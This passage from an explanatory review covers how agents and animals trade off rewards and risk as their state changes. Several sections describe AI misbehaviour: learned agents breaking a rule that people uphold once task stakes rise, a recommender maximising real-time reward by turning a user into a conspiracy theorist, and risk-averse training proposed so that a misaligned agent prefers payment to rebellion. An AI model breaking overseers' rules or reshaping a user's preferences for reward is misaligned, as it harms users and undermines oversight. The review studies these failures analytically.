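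They illustrate this with 144 simulated situations. When u_C is below 2, people sometimes reward the task and sometimes the rule, depending on the stakes. When u_C is 2 or more, they never reward the task. The best-fitting fixed weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. The table shows how often two agents break the rule when u_C is 2.5, where people never want it broken. The second agent counts how often people have rewarded the task in each situation. It starts with no preference for either and has seen each situation with u_T up to 3 about 139 times.

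| Value of the task, u_T | Fixed weights | Counting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 78% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 50% |

The fixed weights fail as the task becomes more valuable. The counting agent ignores the value of the task, but when a request is more urgent than any it has seen, it treats the request as new and falls back on its starting guess. It could avoid this if it recognised that the new request resembled earlier ones with the same conduct stakes and treated it like them. Small neural networks that Brennan and colleagues trained to predict what people reward did this fairly well, breaking the rule 8 or 9 per cent of the time at a task value of 6. Oddly, a network that also received an input marking the forbidden situations did worse, breaking it 43 per cent of the time.

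To put a cost on such errors, Brennan and colleagues imagine a large population of copies of an agent. In each generation, people reward either the task or the rule, and the choice is the same for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action leave m successors each, and the rest leave none. If people reward the task with probability p and a share f of the copies choose it, the population's expected log growth is

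ln m + p·ln f + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. Growth regret is the shortfall from that maximum:

p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For example, if people reward the task 80 per cent of the time and only half the copies choose it, the regret is 0.19 per generation. After ten generations, the population is typically about 15 per cent of the size it could have been. Across the 144 situations, the best fixed weights have an average regret of 0.074, compared with 0.005 for the counting agent after 20,000 generations. The counting agent overtakes the fixed weights after about nine encounters with each situation.

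Growth regret rests on strong assumptions: that all copies share the same fate, that a wrong choice leaves no successors, and that the population is so large that luck in individual choices averages out. If each copy faced a separate reward, the best policy would always take the action people reward more often. Matching frequencies is also a strange way to serve one person. If someone wants a document sent on 80 per cent of occasions, and the assistant can't tell which occasions those are, sending it every time is right 80 per cent of the time, while sending it on a random 80 per cent of occasions is right only 68 per cent of the time.

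The warning about high stakes follows from the formula for f, so it doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, but it does require the linear form. A reward model trained on human judgments can be far more flexible than two fixed weights, as Brennan and colleagues point out. A designer could also cap the value of a task. With a cap of 3, the agent in the table would still break the rule up to 29 per cent of the time, which is too often for a rule that nobody wants broken.

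A designer who is sure of the rule can forbid the action outright. The prohibition then holds at any stakes, but the agent can never learn that the rule was mistaken. If the agent instead learns the rule from human choices, later training can correct it or undo it. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent that has seen people uphold a rule 100 times is likely to first break it after about 12 rounds of training that reward only task completion, and after 100 rounds it will break the rule more often than not.

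### The wrong budget

Planning for the right goal would have saved the player with 5 points. But an agent also has to plan around the right resources, and the agent's resources may differ from those of the person it works for. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that must stop when their budget runs out and that bear no losses beyond that budget.

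Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the total reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time and otherwise dissatisfies them. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies them 95 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied.

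The moderate answer is best for the user, with an average value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for the extreme one. But if one round remains and the user's satisfaction stands at 10, the assistant can lose only those 10 points. To the assistant, the moderate answer is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme answer 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It therefore chooses the extreme answer, although nobody gave it a preference for risk.

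The table extends the calculation to other levels of satisfaction, still with one round left.

| Satisfaction so far | Ask for detail | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

The assistant makes the choice its user would want only when satisfaction is above 50. With many rounds left, an assistant with a small budget errs in the opposite direction. It keeps asking for more detail because losing the conversation would mean losing all later rewards.

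Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 points to 1,000 doesn't help, because an assistant with 10 points can lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer who can adjust only the rewards for outcomes has to make a different action more attractive. That action must share no outcomes with the harmful one, or any bonus would apply to both. A larger reward for a satisfied user would favour the extreme answer, which satisfies users most often. A larger reward for a neutral user works, but the bonus has to exceed 8 points before asking for detail scores higher than the extreme answer. The assistant then asks a question worth 1 to the user instead of giving the moderate answer worth 7.

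A longer planning horizon is another option. In the assistant example, the agent with a low budget stops taking the risky action once its horizon reaches between 100 and 200 rounds. But a longer horizon can also make the agent too cautious, and planning further ahead takes more computation.

The simplest remedy would be to count the whole loss against the agent, even after the conversation has ended. Jarne Ornia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent is liable only for losses up to its budget. That assumption is reasonable for a trading agent whose firm goes bankrupt, but a designer who controls the training score can often subtract the full 100 points.

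Jarne Ornia and colleagues also assume in their mathematics that there is a single resource, that probabilities are known and that the agent plans perfectly. In an informal test, they asked five language models to play a game with a starting budget of $1. On each round, a silver coin paid $1 for certain and a golden coin won or lost $10 with equal probability. With three rounds to play, starting with gold leads to an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver, if a player who goes broke doesn't owe the rest of the loss. Three reasoning models from early 2025 chose gold when told to think as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver, which is then the better start. The researchers don't present these results as statistical evidence. The prompt also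 didn't specify who would pay the other $9 after a first-round loss, so choosing gold relied on the assumption that the player wouldn't owe it.

### Which of a person's trade-offs should count?

An agent that predicts a person's choices perfectly in every state still has to decide which of those choices to act on. This is easy when the person is the player in the ten-point game, whose goal is the same at 5 points as at 8. It is hard when someone values the same outcomes differently at different times.

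The hunger experiment by Levy and colleagues may be an example of this. A 50% chance of winning $10 was worth about $3.09 to people after lunch and $3.44 when they were hungry. Suppose an agent has to choose for a hungry person between that gamble and a sure $3.25. The person would choose the gamble now but would have taken the sure money after lunch. Adding hunger to the state lets the agent predict both choices, but doesn't determine which one it should follow.

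In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set up a framework for cases where an agent's actions can change the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for each transition depends on the starting state, the action and the resulting state, and also on θ. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the designer has to choose which θ's evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice and find a weakness in each.

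| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the agent for making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping them improve on that |
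| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they change | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option |

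One of their examples shows how following a person's current wishes can go wrong. An agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first, which gives a reward of −100, but once he believes them he values each further one at 100. Showing him theories for three steps gives a net reward of 100, so an agent that maximises real-time reward turns him into a conspiracy theorist. An agent that follows Bob's initial wishes avoids this if he starts out sceptical, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one.

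Risk attitudes that depend on recent losses could create similar incentives. In the earlier prospect theory example, a person with an unsettled $30 loss values a long shot at 7.6 more than declining it, but at 2.3 less than declining it once the loss is settled. A betting app that maximised how much its users liked each offer at the time would therefore do better by keeping their losses unsettled, even if it judged their preferences correctly.

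A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives, because the app would have less time to benefit from the change, but it doesn't remove all of them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon chooses it when one with a longer horizon may not.

Unambiguous desirability, their own proposal, works better for modest changes in risk attitude than for Bob's case. The agent may act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the agent did nothing. If doing nothing leaves the hungry person with the sure sum, the agent takes the gamble when that sum is below $3.09 and keeps the money otherwise. It overrules the hungry person's wish to gamble only between $3.09 and $3.44. Bob's two versions disagree so completely that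 the agent can never act. The outcome also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the person would otherwise have gambled, the agent would leave the gamble in place at $3.25.

### A separate attitude for the agent's own resources

An agent may also control money or computing power of its own, and the designer can choose its risk attitude towards these resources without asking what any person prefers. For example, the agent could follow its user's risk attitude when it spends the user's money and keep a constant risk attitude when it uses its own resources.

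In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examine how to give an agent a constant attitude to risk. They build on a 2026 proposal by Thornley and MacAskill, who argue that a misaligned agent would be less dangerous if it were strongly averse to risk over resources, because people could then pay it to cooperate. The recommended utility function is exponential, −exp(−0.01x), with x in dollars. An agent with this utility function values a 1 per cent chance of a billion dollars at about $1, while a risk-neutral agent values it at $10 million. The risk-averse agent could therefore prefer a small, reliable payment to a rebellion that would probably fail.

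Choices under exponential utility don't depend on wealth, so a trainer can tell which answer is correct without knowing what the agent owns. That is a reason to give agents exponential utility, whether or not people have such preferences.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open-weight models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. They compared these models with others trained directly on menus of gambles. When they changed the format, for example by placing the decision inside a longer task, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the menu-trained models. But for Gemma, the menu-trained models did as well or better, and the larger character-trained model was too cautious on every gamble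 close to indifference.

The results also raise a problem for separating the agent's money from the user's. In the Gemma models, the trained risk aversion spread to money the model handled for a user, though more weakly than to its own computing time. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as a test of how far the training carries over, but it would be a fault in an agent meant to follow its user's attitude to risk. A user more willing to take risks would get a more cautious agent than they wanted, and an agent that learned only from its own past decisions could not detect the mismatch.

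A constant utility function doesn't guarantee constant behaviour either. Suppose an agent with this exponential utility must choose between the silver and golden coins with one round left. If it has $100, the golden coin is worth about −$0.50 to it, so it takes the sure $1. If it has only $1 and can't lose more than that, the golden coin is worth about $4.35 to it, so it gambles. Its choices are independent of its wealth only while it can cover its losses.

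## How can a model let trade-offs vary, and can data tell such models apart?

An agent that acts for someone whose state changes needs a model whose predictions can change with that state. The modeller has to decide which part of the model will vary.

| Approach | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Richer features | How much a feature matters in each context | The reward weights |
| Drifting weights | The weights, gradually | The features |
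| Switching goals | Which reward function is active | A small set of reward functions |
| Risk measure | Nothing within one person | The reward and one rule for judging uncertain outcomes |
| Planning depth | How far ahead the person looks | The reward |
| Survival objective | The weights, as the objective requires | The objective |

### Putting the context into the features

Someone may want a kitchen robot to keep its arm well away from a hot stove, yet not care how close it gets when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, treat this as one constant preference for safety. Their reward is

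R(s) = θ1·φ1′(s) + θ2·φ2′(s) + …

where the weights θ never change. Each φ′ is a "calibrated" feature, a number between 0 and 1 that a small neural network computes from the raw feature (such as distance from the stove) and the rest of the scene.

The robot learns each calibrated feature by showing a person two scenes and asking which one better respects that feature alone. The person can also call the scenes equal, as they would for any two distances from a cold stove. The robot then learns the weights by asking which of two scenes the person prefers overall.

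Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil past a stove and a laptop or a person. They compared their method with others that learn a shared representation from many people's preferences. When context affected one feature and the robot could ask only five or ten questions about overall preferences, the new method was up to 15 per cent more accurate than the best alternative. It needed about a tenth as many of these questions to reach the same accuracy. This advantage shrank when context affected all three features. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which favoured the method in a way that real people's preferences might not.

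Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat should affect the distances it keeps. They answered 100 questions per feature and rated unlabelled versions of each feature trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, along with the raw feature. They rated every trained version above the raw one, and the version trained on 50 answers above the one trained on 25, but using 100 brought no clear improvement over 50. Six people agreed on how sharpness should matter, and the other six described five different patterns. The study tested single features, so it can't show whether people's trade-offs between features stay constant when the context changes.

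Choices alone can't show whether the context changes a feature or its weight. If a hot stove makes distance three times as important, the modeller can triple either the feature or its weight, and the product is the same. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues separate the two only by asking people about each feature directly, which works if people can answer without being influenced by their overall preference.

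The balloon-game model from Liu and colleagues also includes context in its features, by recording where recent balloons burst. In the fitted weights, bolder students relied more on the number of pumps so far, and cautious students more on the previous burst. The model predicted the bolder group's later choices better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.89 compared with −1.4 (closer to zero is better). But these scores compare two groups of people under one model. Liu and colleagues didn't fit a version without the history features, so we can't tell from the scores whether history improved the predictions. A burst may also have changed what students believed about the next balloon, rather than what they wanted.

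### Letting the weights drift

The best-studied data for models with changing weights come from ten mice that researchers kept short of water. Each mouse spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had a water port. The mice could come and go from their home cage and each made over a hundred trips.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at location s, t seconds into a trip, as

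r_t(s) = α1(t)·u1(s) + α2(t)·u2(s)

Each u is a map that gives every location a reward, and each α is the weight on that map. The method learns both from the trips and assumes that each weight equals its value one second earlier plus a small random change.

They fitted the model to 160 trips and kept 40 similar ones for testing. One map rewarded the water port and the other rewarded home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, while the weight on the home map rose. Home became the more rewarding place after about six seconds. The model predicted the test trips far better than two models with fixed rewards.

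This shows that a fixed reward for each location isn't enough, but what the mice wanted may not have changed. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk gained nothing by staying. A mouse whose desire for water and for home stayed constant would still go to the port, drink and leave. A fixed-reward model could predict this if its state recorded the last drink.

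The weights also depend only on the seconds since the mouse entered, and all trips share them, so they describe a typical trip rather than one mouse's thirst. In the model, the mouse plans at each second as if its current weights will last forever. A mouse that knew it would soon want to go home might choose a different route.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, write the reward as r(s,a,t) = φ(s,a)·w(t), with features φ that they learn from how actions change the state. In their model, the total value of an action is a weighted sum of the same features:

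Q(s,a,t) = φ(s,a)·u(t), where u(t) = w(t) + γ × (expected future value)

The expected future value in this formula is a list of numbers, one per feature. The distinction between u and w matters when fitting changing weights to choices, because u can change while w stays constant. In a task with a deadline, for example, future value changes as time runs out. An analyst who treated the fitted u as the person's reward weights would wrongly conclude that the person's preferences had changed. Wang and colleagues recover w by subtracting the expected future value, but this requires a correct model of what the animal or person expects to happen next.

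### Switching between goals

A mouse might want water and then suddenly want to go home. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models such changes with K fixed reward functions and a table of probabilities for switching between them. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, alternates between estimating which reward function was active at each step and refitting the reward functions to those estimates.

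The goal-switching model predicted held-out behaviour on the water-restricted mice's trips better than the drifting-weight model did. The version with two goals, which Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty" and "tired", scored best on a measure that penalises extra parameters. They conclude that steps describe natural changes of goal better than a smooth curve does.

The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two methods also use different procedures to find a reward. In a simulated grid, the method from Zhu and colleagues did better even when both methods had only one reward, so neither could switch. A fair test would use the same procedure for drifting weights and switching goals. The smooth curve in the drifting-weight model is also weak evidence of drift, since mice that switch abruptly at different times would show a gradual decline on average.

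Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the chance of switching depend on the mouse's location, and let each reward depend on its previous location as well as its current one:

P(next goal | current goal, location) and r_goal(location, previous location)

They used 238 recordings of 500 steps each, instead of selected trips of about 20 steps. With three goals (water, home and exploring), both additions improved the predictions. In the exploring mode, a mouse already at the port got a normalised reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7 for reaching it. The previous location therefore partly substitutes for a variable recording whether the mouse has just drunk. Versions that remembered three or four locations predicted the mice's behaviour even better, although they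 divided the recordings into goals in nearly the same way.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the table of switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. If f_k is the network's weight on goal k and π_k is the behaviour that goal would produce, the chance of an action is

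P(a) = f_1·π_1(a) + f_2·π_2(a) + …

This approach can represent goals that depend on a running count. In one simulation, an agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, and the network's estimate of the agent's goal tracked the hidden count of hits.

On the 238 mouse recordings, the network with three goals had a test log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for the model from Ke and colleagues. The table shows how the score changed with the number of goals. Its last column shows the typical probability the model gave to what the mouse did, if the scores are natural logarithms per step. Choosing at random among the four actions would give 25 per cent.

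| Number of goals | Test log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

The fit keeps improving beyond three goals, though by smaller amounts, so fit alone can't determine how many goals a mouse has. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because they could name each one. In recordings of people steering robot arms, the fit also kept improving up to six goals, but the goals added from the fifth onwards described brief adjustments of the gripper.

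These scores may also overstate how well the network forecasts. Sheng and colleagues describe its input at each step as the mouse's location and action at that step. If they computed the test scores with this input, the network already had the action it was supposed to predict, and could put more weight on whichever goal made that action more likely. Adding goals would then improve the scores even if the mouse had only one. Leaving the current action out of the input would remove the problem.

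### Keeping the reward fixed

A modeller can also leave the reward alone and change how the person judges risk. One rule is to average only the worst part of the possible outcomes. Suppose someone judges a bet by its worst 80 per cent. An even chance of winning 60 or losing 40 is then worth

(0.5 × (−40) + 0.3 × 60) / 0.8 = −2.5

so they refuse it, although it gains 10 on average. This rule belongs to a family called coherent risk measures. Under any measure in the family, adding a sure sum to every outcome adds that sum to the value, and multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies the value by ten. The person therefore refuses this bet whether they own 100 or 1,000, and also refuses it at a tenth of the stakes.

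In 2017, Sumeet Singh, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues fitted coherent risk measures to ten people playing a driving game, and found that their styles ranged from risk-neutral to highly cautious. The fitted measures described the drivers better than a risk-neutral model. But the model gives each driver a single measure that applies in every situation, so it can explain why two people drive differently on the same road but not why one person drives differently after a near miss. A measure that changed with the driver's state could explain that, but it would raise the same questions as changing weights.

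Planning depth can vary too. A person in state s looks d(s) steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over those steps. In the ten-point game, a player with 5 points and two turns left should play safe. A tired player who wants the same prize but looks only one turn ahead gambles, because the sure option leaves them at 8, short of the target, while the gamble has an even chance of reaching 11.

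A survival objective determines how the weights change with an animal's reserves. For the foraging animals described earlier, with reproductive value V(x) at reserves x, the weight on food is V′(x) and the weight on danger is −V(x), so specifying V once gives the weights at every level of reserves. In the earlier example, the trade-off rate was 0.452 at reserves of 2 and 0.016 at reserves of 20. The same formula predicts 0.058 at reserves of 10, whereas a straight line between the two rates would predict 0.258, more than four times as much. An experiment at reserves of 10 could therefore count against the objective, but a model with a separate free weight at each level would fit any result.

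### One change in behaviour, five explanations

Suppose a player in the ten-point game has 5 points and two turns left. Their chance of winning is 1 if they take the sure 3 and 0.75 if they gamble first. With softmax noise of σ = 0.25, they gamble 27 per cent of the time. On another day, after a row with a neighbour, they gamble 40 per cent of the time. At least five changes would produce exactly this increase:

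- They have come to like variance, with a weight of 0.066 on the variance of the current choice (in units of log-odds).
- Their goal and noise are the same, but on 57 per cent of occasions they hold 2 more points than the analyst recorded.
- They look only one turn ahead on 21 per cent of occasions.
- They believe the gamble pays off 68 per cent of the time instead of 50.
- They choose more carelessly, with σ at 0.62.

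The second explanation is an extreme case of the curved-utility account, because the player's utility function is fixed but jumps at 10 points, and their resources determine whether each option leaves them above or below the jump.

Data from other situations can separate the five explanations, but no amount of data from this one can. The table gives each explanation's prediction for how often the player gambles in different situations, including a game in which the points do not count.

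| What changed | 5 points, two turns left | 5 points, last turn | 8 points, last turn | Points count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Liking for variance | 40% | 93% | 20% | 64% |
| Unrecorded points | 40% | 45% | 34% | 50% |
| Planning depth | 40% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Belief about the odds | 40% | 94% | 22% | 50% |
| Noise | 40% | 69% | 31% | 50% |

Shallow planning makes no difference on the last turn, because there is nothing left to plan. Noise pulls both last-turn choices towards 50 per cent. A liking for variance and an inflated belief about the odds lead to almost the same choices until the points become worthless. After that, only the liking for variance still favours the gamble.

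In switching models, noise can also be mistaken for a goal. Zhu and colleagues fitted three goals to nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. In the mode they call "disengaged", a mouse that had just made an error picked either spout about equally often. The model gives this mode its own reward function, but the mouse may still have wanted water but stopped paying attention. The drifting-weight model from Ashwood and colleagues has a similar problem, because the size of its weights also reflects how consistently the mouse chooses.

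If the reward can change freely at every step, it can explain any behaviour at all. Let π_t(a|s) be the probability of action a at time t, and set the reward to

r_t(s,a) = ln π_t(a|s)

With these rewards, every state's future value is zero in the softmax model, and the model reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. It would perfectly fit the choices of a random chooser, a careful planner or a person with changing tastes. Every usable model therefore has to restrict the changes, for instance by keeping them small or penalising frequent switches.

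Another restriction is to choose the explanation with the fewest reward changes. This is sensible when goals rarely change, but the number of changes depends on which features the model uses. If a player's last-turn choices alternate between 5 and 8 points, a model with variance as its only feature needs a new weight at every choice, while a model based on reaching the target needs no changes.

Questions about preferences can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better, then assume that people add up the reward within each clip. Bradley Knox and colleagues found that people's answers also reflect how good the starting and ending situations are. One way to express this, when actions have certain results, is to score a clip by its regret:

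regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the value function. In one clip from the ten-point game, a player goes from 5 points to 8 with one turn left. In another, a player goes from 0 to 3 with one turn left. Both gained 3 points. But the first player went from a certain win to a certain win, with a regret of 0, while the second gave up a one-in-four chance and can no longer win, with a regret of 0.25. A person who prefers the first clip may simply be considering what comes next. An analyst who added up the points would have to explain the preference by saying that points are worth more to people who already have some.

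### A test that could separate them

The studies of mice test their models on new recordings made under the same conditions as the old ones. A model can do well on this test by fitting behaviour under those conditions, even if it is wrong about the cause. A better test would change the conditions and compare the results with predictions made beforehand from each model.

The first part could use the ten-point game. The experimenter randomly sets each player's starting points, number of turns (one to three) and prize (£1 or £10), so that resources, time left and stakes vary independently. Players watch the coin that decides each gamble, and the experimenter sometimes checks their beliefs by asking for their chance of winning it. Every situation comes up several times in random order, so players are no more likely to be short of points late in the session than early in it.

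The analyst fits each model to last-turn choices at 5 and 8 points and withholds those at 6 and 7. If players have a fixed goal, they should gamble 88 per cent of the time at 6 points, where the sure option leaves them one point short of the target, and 12 per cent at 7, where it just reaches the target. A model with a calibrated feature that changes smoothly with points would predict about 66 and 34 per cent. A model whose weights depend only on the time since the session started would treat the two scores alike and predict about 50 per cent for both.

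The experimenter then raises the target to 12. A player with 8 points now needs the gamble to reach it, so the fixed-goal model predicts that the rate of gambling will jump from 12 to 88 per cent. A model that has learned "people with 8 points play safe" predicts no change until it gets new data. Under a fixed goal, raising the prize from £1 to £10 shouldn't reverse any of these choices, though it may make them more consistent.

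For the second part, players make ordinary cash bets with no target, from a game balance that the experimenter assigns at random. The basic bet is an even chance of winning 60 or losing 40. Three people who all refuse it with a balance of 100 could still differ in the other two situations:

| Model | Balance 100 | Balance 1,000 | Balance 100, a tenth of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights on mean and variance | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
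| Logarithmic utility of the balance | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Coherent risk measure (worst 80 per cent) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A survival objective predicts that extra money matters most just below the level the player needs. An experimenter can test this by choosing a random half of the players and making any of them who finish below a set level lose everything. The weights should then change around that level for this half only, and by the amount the value function implies. If the weights also change in the other half, the players are responding to something the objective leaves out.

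Repeated choices show whether weights drift or switch. Suppose a person gambles half the time overall. If their choices are merely noisy, two answers to the same question agree 50 per cent of the time. If they instead alternate between a bold mode, in which they gamble 88 per cent of the time, and a cautious one, in which they gamble 12 per cent of the time, two answers agree 79 per cent of the time within a mode and 21 per cent across modes. Agreement would fall gradually as the questions get further apart if the weight drifts, but would drop suddenly if it switches, then recover when the earlier mode returns. If only the recorded state matters, the distance between the questions should make no difference.

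The experimenter has to choose the situations carefully, because small changes in a player's choices take many repeats to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one player's change from 27 to 40 per cent, the experimenter would need about 200 answers in each state. On the last turn at 5 points, the unrecorded-points explanation predicts a fall from 88 to 45 per cent, and about 15 answers in each state would be enough. The experimenter could therefore learn more about one person from a short experiment built around situations where the models predict different choices than from a long one that repeats a single gamble.

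Researchers could run a similar test in the maze by letting a random half of the mice drink just before they enter. The drifting weights from Ashwood and colleagues, applied without refitting, predict that these mice will make the same early rush to the port, because the weights depend only on the time since entry. A model with a fixed liking for water and a record of the last drink predicts that they will explore or go home. If they run to the port anyway, the record of the last drink doesn't explain the original trips, and habit or a real change in what the mouse wants becomes a more likely explanation.
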